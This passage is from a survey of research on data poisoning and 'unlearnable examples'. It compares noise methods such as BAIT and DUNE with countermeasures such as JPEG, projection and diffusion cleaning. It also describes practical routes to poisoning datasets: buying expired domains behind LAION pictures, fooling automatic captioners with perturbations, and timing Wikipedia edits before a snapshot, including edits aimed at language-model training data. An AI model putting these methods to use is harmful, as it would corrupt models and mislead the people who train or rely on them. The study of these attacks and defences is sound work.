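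Even the robust noise offers much less protection once the trainer has some unaltered images. Fu and colleagues applied it to 80% of CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the full set at a radius of 4/255. The network reached 88.09% accuracy, compared with 79.41% when trained on the unaltered 20% alone and 89.51% when none of the images were altered. The noise protected the data better at a radius of 2/255, where training on the mixture gave 82.98%, slightly below the 83.37% from the unaltered 20% alone.

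They tested Yuan and Wu's neural tangent noise in the same way. With 80% of the images altered and a radius of 2/255, accuracy was 91.74%, compared with 92.37% for unaltered data. With all of the images altered, it was 85.13%. By either baseline, this noise has little effect when the trainer uses adversarial training and a fifth of the data is unaltered.

### Compression, colour changes and other transformations

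Another approach is to transform the images before training, but common data augmentations do not help much. Fowl and colleagues tried blanking out part of each image, pasting in a piece of another, blending two images, smoothing, and adding random noise. Test accuracy stayed between 6.55% and 15.86%. Blending two altered images, for example, blends their patterns and labels in the same proportions, so the patterns still predict the labels. Huang and colleagues tried four kinds of augmentation on error-minimising noise and reached 58.51% at best.

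Compression can do much better. JPEG describes each small block of an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, then stores the fine ones less precisely. This may erase a faint perturbation made of fine detail, but it preserves larger features such as the outline of a cat. Converting to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value, which removes any pattern that depends on colour differences.

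Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe a more elaborate method from Hapuarachchi and colleagues, who add transformed copies of the images to the training set. The transformations include blurring, swapping colour channels, and thresholding, which turns values above a cut-off white and the rest black. The trainer tries different combinations and judges each by the resulting model's accuracy on a small set of unaltered images. This requires many training runs as well as the unaltered images.

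#### Choosing transformations by their effect on the loss

UEraser, a 2023 method, makes several transformed versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The reasoning is that a network that relies on the noise has a very low loss while the noise is intact, so a transformation that raises the loss has probably damaged the noise.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, tried to learn the transformations. They first train a surrogate on the altered images until it relies on the noise. Then they use gradient steps to find combinations of up to 18 operations that raise the surrogate's loss, with a penalty for changing the picture too much. They train a new network on images transformed with these combinations.

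The learned combinations beat random ones when they were tested on the same kind of noise they were learned on. On ResNet-18, they raised accuracy from 77.29% to 80.00% for error-minimising noise and from 80.28% to 85.88% for neural tangent noise. Combinations learned on error-minimising noise often failed on other kinds of noise. On autoregressive noise, they reached only 22.10% accuracy, compared with 48.01% for random combinations.

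The older UEraser, which uses a fixed list of three transformations, did better than the learned combinations on all six altered datasets, with accuracy between 83.88% and 90.21%. But when the transformations were badly ordered, its accuracy on error-minimising noise was 69.24%. It can also need 200 passes through the data, compared with about 30 for ordinary training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, got much weaker results from UEraser. For autoregressive noise, they measured 45.83% accuracy, while Dang and colleagues measured 89.36%. For Self-Ensemble Protection, the figures were 22.79% and 89.74%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' general set-up used 80 passes and a learning rate ten times higher, which may account for some of the difference. A countermeasure's failure in one paper is therefore weak evidence that the protection is strong.

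### Removing linear patterns

If a linear classifier can predict the labels from the altered images, its weights show the trainer where to find the pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues turned this into a countermeasure called orthogonal projection. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the altered images and collects its weights, one list per class. The next step is to find a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix Q, that span the same space. The trainer then subtracts from every image the part that lies along those directions:

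cleaned image = x − QQᵀx

For CIFAR-10, this removes at most 10 directions out of 3,072, so most of the image remains. Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that it raised ResNet-18's accuracy on neural tangent noise from 40.78% to 82.21%.

Projection also works against the one-pixel attack, which resisted adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy on those images from 25.32% to 88.98%. It is weakest when a linear classifier can detect little of the perturbation, as with autoregressive noise, where accuracy rose only from 11.68% to 29.45%.

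### Cleaning with generative models

A diffusion model is a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. To clean altered images, the trainer can add enough random noise to hide the perturbation, then use the diffusion model to remove all the noise. The model restores what pictures normally contain, such as fur and sky, so it tends not to restore the poisoner's pattern. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe a version called AVATAR that works on error-minimising, error-maximising and neural tangent noise.

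Another method uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it from that code. Its developers report better results than AVATAR on neural tangent noise. Both methods must process the whole training set before ordinary training can begin, and AVATAR also needs a suitable pretrained diffusion model.

### Which countermeasure works on which noise

Wang and colleagues tested 12 earlier methods against seven countermeasures. The table gives ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for seven of those methods and for their own, DUNE. The diffusion column shows results for ECLIPSE, a cleaning method similar to AVATAR.

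| Method | No countermeasure | Adversarial training | Projection | Greyscale | JPEG | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 18.26% | 69.72% | 64.37% | 89.09% | 78.91% | 82.07% |
| Error-maximising | 31.41% | 82.81% | 46.35% | 20.99% | 81.32% | 86.33% |
| Synthetic | 22.73% | 81.19% | 89.73% | 67.83% | 79.50% | 84.58% |
| Autoregressive | 11.68% | 83.80% | 29.45% | 38.87% | 81.33% | 87.16% |
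| Robust error-minimising | 25.81% | 59.12% | 30.18% | 66.16% | 80.99% | 82.05% |
| One pixel | 25.32% | 40.28% | 88.98% | 27.33% | 80.87% | 61.47% |
| Class-by-class blurring | 25.48% | 49.32% | 28.66% | 22.89% | 43.31% | 34.18% |
| DUNE | 13.26% | 24.96% | 12.81% | 10.18% | 28.88% | 57.49% |

JPEG compression is the most dependable countermeasure against the earlier methods. It brought accuracy to between 78% and 82% for all of them except the blurring method, which changes much more than fine detail. COIN, which applies random matrix transformations, worked best on blurred images, bringing accuracy to 72.02%. For each of the other 11 earlier methods, at least one countermeasure brought accuracy to 82% or more.

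Wang and colleagues rank methods by average accuracy across all the countermeasures, including the case with none. This average underestimates the accuracy a trainer can reach, because the trainer can try several countermeasures and keep the best one. For robust error-minimising noise, the average is 52.46% but the best result is 82.05%. Choosing the best countermeasure requires some unaltered images for testing.

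#### Noise in two forms at once

DUNE combines two perturbations. One is a version of class-targeted noise within the usual 8/255 limit. The other shifts the overall levels of red, green and blue by fixed amounts that differ from class to class. JPEG compression and adversarial training mainly suppress fine detail, so the colour shift survives them. The poisoner computes both perturbations using five snapshots of a surrogate model instead of one.

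Wang and colleagues tested JPEG compression against different combinations of the attack's parts. Compression restored ResNet-18's accuracy to 80.66% with the fine noise alone, to 42.54% with the colour shifts added, and to 31.18% with the snapshots added as well.

A trainer who suspects DUNE can remove each part of it in turn. When Wang and colleagues rescaled each image's colour channels separately, which erases a constant shift, and then applied JPEG compression, accuracy rose to 67.97%, still well below the 79% to 82% the same combination gave for older methods. But DUNE adds its colour shifts on top of the usual perturbation of up to 8/255, so some of its advantage may come from changing the images more.

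### Starting from a pretrained network

Starting from a pretrained network also seems to help, though Hapuarachchi and Xiong's comparison could not isolate the effect of the starting weights. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that these weights matter in *When Priors Backfire*. They replaced the layers of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18, step by step, with randomly initialised ones. Each replacement lowered the test accuracy after training on altered CIFAR-10 images.

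They attribute this to the pretrained layers, which already respond to visible content such as wings and wheels. The network can easily link these responses to the labels, so the noise is no longer the easier pattern to learn.

The fully pretrained ResNet-18 reached 84.10% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10, 61.82% with error-minimising noise, 54.20% with synthetic noise and 74.46% with robust error-minimising noise. Among earlier methods, Game Unlearnable Example produced the lowest accuracy, 23.17%, but a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.42% on its images.

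Pretraining therefore helps a lot but does not always remove the effect of the noise. The 84.10% accuracy on unaltered images is also about 10 points below what ResNet-18 usually reaches when trained from random weights. Stronger pretrained networks can do better. Li and colleagues report that some vision transformers, a newer type of image network, exceeded 90% on one kind of altered CIFAR-10 data.

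#### Noise designed to withstand pretraining

Li and colleagues' answer is a method called BAIT, which computes noise strong enough to overrule what a pretrained network sees. Each class has its own perturbation, and the poisoner solves a two-level problem:

choose P to minimise L(f(xᵢ + Pⱼ; θ*), j)

where θ* is the θ that minimises L(f(xᵢ + Pᵢ; θ), i)

Here xᵢ is an image of class i, Pⱼ is the perturbation for a different class j, and f is a pretrained surrogate. The lower line simulates training, where each image has its own class's noise and the correct label. The upper line requires the noise for "truck" to make the surrogate classify a picture of a cat as a truck. The noise in the published truck pictures is then a better clue to the label "truck" for the network than the truck itself.

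The poisoner starts with the wrong classes that the surrogate ranks as most plausible, then uses random ones, and ends with the least plausible. On CIFAR-10, the first stage alone reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.68%, and all three stages reduced it to 14.40%. Error-minimising noise, an older method, left accuracy at 59.84% even when it was computed with a pretrained surrogate.

BAIT also survived moderate JPEG compression. Accuracy was 15.91% at a quality setting of 90 and 27.48% at 20. At 10 it rose to 68.08%, only 6 points below the result for unaltered images compressed in the same way. Li and colleagues give this less weight because such strong compression leaves obvious defects in the images. Those defects matter little to a trainer who wants only an accurate classifier, since 68% is far more useful than 14%. The only other countermeasures they tested against BAIT,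 three common augmentations, left accuracy at 21.08% or below.

### Claims of provable protection

Most attacks designed to withstand countermeasures are supported only by experiments, so a new transformation can defeat them. Provably Unlearnable Examples is meant to offer a guarantee. Hapuarachchi and colleagues compared their transformations with projection on 13 methods, including this one, and found improvements on all except Provably Unlearnable Examples and the one-pixel attack.

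An exception in that comparison means only that the new transformations did no better than projection, which works very well on the one-pixel attack, so this is not strong evidence that the protection holds.

A proof can cover only the kinds of training it assumes. No proof could guarantee low accuracy for every trainer, because a trainer can always add unaltered images from elsewhere or discard the altered ones. Hapuarachchi and colleagues found in their own experiments that unaltered images from other sources were enough to get around the protection.

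The trainer also benefits from acting after the owner. The owner alters an image once, before publishing it, while the trainer can keep a copy and wait for a better countermeasure. Lu and colleagues mention the criticism that such protection gives "a false sense of security". For example, the best augmentation that the inventors of error-minimising noise tried against it in 2021 gave 58.51% accuracy, but greyscale conversion has since restored accuracy to 89.09%.

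### Why label repair does not help

None of these countermeasures changes a label. People who check the labels will find nothing wrong, because each label fits its image. Relabelling each image to match its nearest neighbours can at best leave the correct labels unchanged, and it may introduce mistakes. Fowl and colleagues did restore much of the accuracy by relabelling, but they needed the poisoner's surrogate model.

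Error-minimising noise lowers the loss on altered images, so methods such as DivideMix, which discard the labels of high-loss examples, are likely to discard labels from the wrong examples. According to Dang and colleagues, UEraser and some compression methods treat an unusually low training loss as a sign that an image has been altered.

Suppose 40,000 CIFAR-10 images carry error-minimising noise and 10,000 do not. After a few passes, the altered images might have an average loss of 0.05 and the unaltered ones an average loss of 1. A rule that keeps only the labels of low-loss examples would keep those of the altered images and discard those of the unaltered ones. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, the 10,000 unaltered images accounted for nearly all of the network's accuracy.

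Reversing the rule would help here, because the trainer would keep the ordinary images. But if the dataset contained random wrong labels instead, the reversed rule would keep the mislabelled images and discard the correctly labelled ones. The trainer cannot tell from the loss alone which rule to use.

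## Does unlabelled web data make the clean-label setting realistic?

Researchers give two reasons for studying generalisation attacks that leave labels unchanged. Yuan and Wu consider the owner of a labelled dataset that other people use legitimately. The owner could falsify the labels but chooses not to, because false labels would also harm those users. Hapuarachchi and colleagues write instead that a substantial portion of web data has no labels until somebody collects it. A person who publishes an unlabelled picture therefore has no label to falsify.

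These reasons involve poisoners who know different things. The dataset owner in Yuan and Wu's paper has all the labels and can use them to compute perturbations. Someone who posts holiday photographs doesn't know which labels a stranger will attach to them, or which other pictures will be in the same training set. Hapuarachchi and colleagues' formal definition includes the training labels, so it fits a dataset owner better than the web publisher they mention.

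### Four premises

Hapuarachchi and colleagues make the argument from web data in one sentence. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. People often publish pictures on the web without class labels.
2. Somebody outside the poisoner's control labels the pictures later.
3. This labeller goes by what a picture looks like.
4. A faint perturbation doesn't change what a picture looks like, so the label is still right.

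If all four are true, the poisoner can alter only the inputs, and the labels stay correct. An outside labeller makes an attack clean-label on the procedural reading, because the poisoner never edits a label. The semantic reading also requires each label to fit its picture, which depends on how the labeller chooses labels and how faint the perturbation is.

The premise about publishing is true if "label" means a class from the trainer's list, because almost nobody posts a photograph marked as one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But many pictures appear with text such as a caption, tag or account name, and some trainers use that text as the label. Whether a picture counts as unlabelled therefore depends on how the trainer wants to use it. Hapuarachchi and colleagues give no figure for how much web data is unlabelled.

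### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet is the best-known case of strangers labelling pictures from the web. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how its creators built it. They chose classes from WordNet, a database that groups nouns by meaning, and entered the names of each class into several search engines, in several languages. For the class "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog". They gave each picture the class they had searched for as its proposed label.

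Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then checked the proposals. They saw a description of one class with a grid of pictures and selected those that contained an object of that class. A picture entered the dataset if a convincing majority selected it. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), at least 10 workers voted on each picture in an initial sample from every class. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the workforce at about 49,000 people in 167 countries.

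This supports the premise that the poisoner doesn't control the labeller, since no publisher could influence that many strangers. An invisible perturbation would be unlikely to change their votes either. An owner who had perturbed pictures before the search would therefore have been a clean-label poisoner on both readings, provided the labels were correct.

The premise that the labeller goes by appearance is partly true of ImageNet. The workers judged by appearance, but they could only accept or reject a label that a search had already proposed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that nobody offered them alternatives, and Tsipras and colleagues add that they did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and if a search for one returned a picture of a similar breed, most non-experts would probably have accepted it.

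This leaves a publisher some indirect influence. If a search engine relies on the text around a picture, a publisher who captions photographs of terriers with the wrong breed could get wrong labels past the workers. Such an attack would be clean-label on the procedural reading but dirty-label on the semantic one. It would work only for classes that ordinary people confuse, because the workers would reject a photograph of a terrier labelled as a church.

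Tsipras and colleagues also measured how often an image's appearance does not determine its label. They had new workers examine 10,000 ImageNet pictures and choose among several plausible labels. In 2,156 of the pictures, the workers found objects from more than one class. For 650 of those, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. For example, people who look at pictures in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often see a military uniform first. A person would accept the original label, but most people would give a different one, so even an unpoisoned dataset can contain labels whose correctness depends on how the question is asked.

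### Captions written by the publisher

In many larger datasets, no workers check the labels. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied ten datasets of web pictures in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). In seven of them, each picture comes with a caption that software extracted from the web page's code. LAION-5B, a dataset of the same kind, has five billion picture-caption pairs. Models that learn to match pictures with text use the captions as labels.

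Here the publisher is also the labeller and can alter the picture, the caption or both, so the argument from unlabelled data does not apply. Likewise, a trainer who builds a face-recognition dataset from social media could use the account name as the label, and the account's owner chooses that name.

Under both readings, a publisher who perturbs a picture but keeps its accurate caption is a clean-label poisoner, and one who replaces an accurate caption with a false one is a dirty-label poisoner. The first publisher chooses to keep the label clean, as Yuan and Wu's dataset owner does.

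The semantic and procedural readings disagree about the attack in *Shadowcast* (2024). Its target is a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text together. The poisoner uses a captioning model to describe a picture, then a language model to rephrase the description so that it emphasises a chosen concept. The new description still matches the picture, partly so that human inspectors will not notice anything wrong. The labels are therefore clean on the semantic reading, but not on the procedural reading, because the poisoner wrote all of them. *Shadowcast* is an integrity attack, because the poisoner wants to steer the model towards the chosen concept.

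### Pictures swapped under fixed captions

Web datasets are often too large to distribute, or contain pictures that their makers are not allowed to copy. The makers instead publish an index of web addresses and captions, and anyone training a model downloads the pictures themselves. A poisoner who controls one of these addresses can change the picture there, but cannot edit its caption in the index.

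Carlini and colleagues showed that this control is cheap. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million pairs. For less than $60 a year, a poisoner could have controlled at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets, or about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. The researchers bought some of these domains, logged the requests to them, and in six months counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

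They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They found captions that already contained the wrong class they wanted, replaced 1,000 of the pictures under such captions (0.00025% of the dataset), and trained a model on the result. The model assigned a chosen picture to that class in 60% of cases. In a second test, a safety filter classified a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

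This poisoner has exactly the permissions described in the argument from web data. The attack is clean-label on the procedural reading, but dirty-label on the semantic reading whenever the new picture does not fit the old caption. The argument fails here because the pictures were labelled before they were poisoned, so a label stays correct only if the change to the picture is small or somebody looks at the picture again.

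An index could include a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does, so that trainers could discard pictures that do not match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six of the ten datasets adopted the checks they recommended. The checks also reject pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing, which seem to be common. About 183 million LAION-400M pictures had changed measurably within a year of its release, and the researchers found nothing malicious in a sample of the domains hosting them. A hash also cannot detect that an owner altered a picture before the index was made, because the picture would still match.

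Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had actually used the attack. In one dataset they checked, only one domain had both a new owner and new pictures, and those pictures were advertisements. Their simulated attacks also aimed to cause specific errors rather than lower overall accuracy. For most of the ten datasets, $1,000 would have bought control of well under 1% of the pictures, far too few for the clean-label perturbations in earlier experiments to reduce overall accuracy much.

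### Automatic labellers that a perturbation can fool

Developers now often replace web captions with ones written by a vision-language model. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked up how the training pictures for 13 image generators had been captioned in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. The developers of ten had documented their method, and all eight of those generators from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 onwards, released in 2023 and 2024, used machine-written captions.

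Automatic captioning again takes control of the label away from the publisher. If somebody publishes a picture of a statue with the caption "cat", the captioning model replaces the caption with a description of a statue. Wu and colleagues note that clean-label perturbations survive this step, because the captioner still describes the picture correctly and the perturbation stays in the image to mislead the image generator.

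But the captioner is itself a network, so a poisoner can aim the perturbation at the captioner instead. To make it describe a statue as a cat, Wu and colleagues solve

choose δ to minimise distance(φ(x + δ), φ(t))

where x is the picture of the statue, t is a picture of a cat, δ is the perturbation, and φ gives the captioner's internal features. They let each colour value change by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit on CIFAR-10. The three captioners they tested gave the intended wrong caption for 71–73% of pictures from one dataset and 89–93% from another. With perturbations adapted for unknown models, the attack also succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioners from Google and Microsoft.

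The wrong captions then degraded the image generators. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pictures, including 125 miscaptioned ones for each of 25 concepts. The model then failed to draw those concepts on request 88–98% of the time, compared with about 9% before poisoning. A quarter of the training pictures were poisoned, and the researchers had kept only perturbed pictures that had fooled the captioner. However, the failure rate was similar, at 97%, when they trained an older version from scratch with only 2.5% of its data poisoned.

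For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the perturbed pictures did slightly more harm than unaltered pictures with equally wrong captions, which had failure rates of 83–92%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation raises the training loss and so causes larger weight updates. The difference nearly disappeared with two larger generators.

The attack is clean-label on the procedural reading, since the poisoner changes only pixels, but dirty-label on the semantic reading, since no person would call the statue a cat. It also breaks the fourth premise, because the perturbation is too faint for a person to notice but the labeller is automated. A perturbation limit keeps a label correct only if the labeller ignores the same small changes that people do.

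Trainers have some protection. Simple transformations of the pictures stopped most of the perturbations from fooling the captioners, although a poisoner who expected the transformations could design perturbations that survive them. Cleaning the pictures with a diffusion model worked better but produced worse captions. Wu and colleagues again studied errors that the poisoner chooses. To make a generator bad at everything, a poisoner would have to fool the captioner on pictures of a great many concepts.

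### Computing perturbations without the trainer's labels

Even if all four premises are true, so that the poisoner controls only the inputs and the labels will be correct, most methods need each picture's label to decide how to alter it. Error-minimising noise, per-class patterns, Yuan and Wu's formula and Liu and colleagues' linear classifier all depend on the label. The clean-label setting seems realistic because the data have no labels yet, but the missing labels also make most clean-label methods harder to use.

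An owner can guess the labels by running an existing classifier on the pictures, but the trainer may sort the same pictures into different classes. One trainer might label a photograph "cat", another "animal" and a third "Persian". *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) reports experiments on this problem. The researchers computed perturbations using labels predicted by a classifier trained on ImageNet, then trained ResNet-18 on the altered pictures with their real labels. The table gives test accuracy on four of the six datasets.

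| Perturbations | Pets (37 breeds) | Cars | Food | ImageNet (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.31% | 67.18% | 78.97% | 77.76% |
| Error-minimising | 52.96% | 54.43% | 75.47% | 74.20% |
| Error-maximising, Fowl and colleagues | 50.86% | 51.91% | 75.07% | 73.76% |
| Deep Confuse | 53.72% | 51.11% | 73.13% | 55.12% |
| Unlearnable Clusters | 12.21% | 33.57% | 55.29% | 54.80% |
| Unlearnable Clusters with CLIP | 4.69% | 4.74% | 19.07% | 39.78% |

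Error-minimising and error-maximising noise lowered accuracy by only 3 to 15 percentage points, even with changes of up to 16/255 allowed. These older methods were extremely effective on CIFAR-10 when the owner and the trainer used the same labels, so the label mismatch caused the small drops.

The new method avoids labels altogether. The owner passes every picture through a surrogate network and records its features, the numbers just before the final layer. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the pictures into ten clusters with similar features. For each cluster, the owner trains a small generator network to produce one perturbation for all of its pictures:

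choose δᵢ to minimise the sum, over all pictures x in cluster i, of distance(f(x + δᵢ), μᵢ₊₁)

Here f gives the surrogate's features, δᵢ is the perturbation for cluster i, and μᵢ₊₁ is the centre of the next cluster. The last cluster moves towards the first. The strongest version uses CLIP as the surrogate. CLIP learned from more than 400 million image-text pairs, so it depends less on any one list of classes.

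When the researchers relabelled the pets with fewer, broader classes, accuracy still fell nearly to chance. The method also worked on two commercial training services whose settings they could not see. Accuracy on the car pictures fell from 48.45% to 22.47% on Microsoft Azure and from 83.74% to 11.49% on Baidu PaddlePaddle. Such tests are rare. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* lists 33 methods of making data unlearnable for models other than image generators, and Unlearnable Clusters is the only one it lists as tested on outside systems.

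The protection may be narrower than these figures imply. A network trained on the altered pet pictures scored more than 60% on test pictures that also carried the perturbations. There were only ten patterns, so a network that relied only on these could give at most ten different answers and, with 37 breeds in equal numbers, be right at most 27% of the time. The network must therefore have learned to tell many breeds apart by their appearance, but in a way that failed without the perturbations. If a social media company altered every upload this way, a trainer's model might still work well on other pictures from the same site.

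The method also assumes that the owner can alter the whole training set. A company that hosts millions of pictures is closer to meeting this assumption than a single user is. When the researchers altered only some of the classes, those classes contributed almost nothing to training, but the network still learned the others.

Later work tries to remove other assumptions about what the owner knows. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* describes T2UE, a 2025 method that computes perturbations from a text description, so the owner does not have to give a private picture to a protection service. The owner must still describe the picture but does not need to guess the trainer's list of classes.

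*MUGEN* (2026) extends the idea to graphs, which are sets of linked items such as the users of a social site. A trainer might want to classify the items, classify whole graphs or predict missing links, and the owner cannot know which. MUGEN produces one altered release that lowers performance on all three tasks. Its developers report that it works across different networks and still works under adversarial training. The owner still has to choose the tasks in advance, so the data may remain useful for a task nobody anticipated.

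### Training without labels

A trainer who collects unlabelled pictures may train a network on them without labelling them first. SimCLR, a widely used form of contrastive learning, makes two randomly altered copies of each picture and trains the network to match each copy with the other in the batch, using the cross-entropy of that choice as the loss.

A per-class pattern does little damage here, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a batch contains 500 pictures, 50 from each of ten classes. A network that guesses at random gives the right partner a probability of 1/500, for a loss of 6.2. If all the frog pictures carry the same pattern, the network can use it to narrow the choice to those 50, which reduces the loss to 3.9. The shared pattern cannot reduce it further because it doesn't distinguish one frog picture from another. A separate pattern for each picture could bring the loss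 to zero if it survives the random alterations.

In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) found that Fowl and colleagues' noise mostly failed against SimCLR and two similar methods, although it is very effective against supervised training. They also attribute this failure to the grouping of the noise by class. Their own attack, Contrastive Poisoning, was the first generalisation attack to work on contrastive learning, but they still found contrastive learning more resistant to poisoning than supervised training.

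An owner who does not know whether the trainer will use labels needs noise that works in both cases. He et al. report that Contrastive Poisoning can also harm supervised models, but *Unlearnable Clusters* cites later work by Ren et al., which found that noise designed for training without labels does not protect data from supervised training. The two findings may concern different versions of the noise.

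The problem was still open when Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) presented their method in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* dates the method to a 2024 conference. Huang and colleagues write that attacks tend to work well against either supervised or self-supervised training (which includes contrastive learning), but not both. Class-by-class blurring was the most dependable across the two, but it was weak against self-supervised training, and stronger blurring degrades the images. Their method is meant to do more damage while keeping the images sharp.

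Much of the other work on unlabelled data concerns backdoors. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) describes experiments in which poisoning a small part of the unlabelled data planted a backdoor that carried over to later tasks. These results show that a poisoner can cause chosen errors without labels, but they are not evidence about overall accuracy.

### Text for language models

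The argument from unlabelled data does not apply to next-word prediction, the first stage of training a language model. Whoever writes the text supplies both the input and the target, so a poisoner can change both even though nobody labels the text later.

Wikipedia is a good example because anyone can edit it. Trainers use periodic copies instead of the live site. Carlini and colleagues showed that a poisoner can predict when the copying software will reach a particular article. A false statement added just before that moment stays in the copy even if an editor removes it minutes later. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words in the training data of BERT, an influential early language model. The poisoner's limits are the time available and the vigilance of other editors.

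Owners of text have begun to protect it as owners of pictures do. *TextCloak* (2026) concerns the later stage of training, in which a language model learns to follow instructions or solve reasoning problems. It describes an earlier method, RegText, which inserts rare words associated with a task so that a model learns misleading links. Someone who publishes questions with their answers controls both, so keeping the answers correct is again a choice.

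### Permission to alter inputs is not success

In Yuan and Wu's formula, the argument from web data concerns T, the set of changes the poisoner may make. It applies to pictures that somebody else labels after publication. For those pictures, the poisoner cannot change Q, the table of label changes, and can change only the rows of P for their own pictures. If the labeller is reliable and the perturbations are faint, the labels will also be correct. Studying poisoners with these limits is reasonable because many people who publish pictures can make no other changes.

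But every premise limits what the poisoner can do, and limits cannot increase the maximum harm the poisoner can cause. The argument is therefore no reason to expect that an attack will work.

The argument from web data also describes a weaker poisoner than most experiments do. A person whose photographs end up in a large web dataset controls a tiny share of it and does not know the trainer's labels. In the experiments with the strongest results, the poisoner altered every training picture and knew every label. The owner of a complete labelled dataset is in that position, so Yuan and Wu's reason for leaving labels alone fits the evidence better than the argument from web data.

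Even that owner can fail if the model starts from pretrained weights. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures that were all altered but correctly labelled. Starting from random weights, the network reached 11.83% test accuracy with neural tangent noise and 13.91% with autoregressive noise. When they started from pretrained weights and kept the first two of the network's four blocks fixed, accuracy rose to 67.12% and 79.27%, compared with 90.54% for unaltered pictures.
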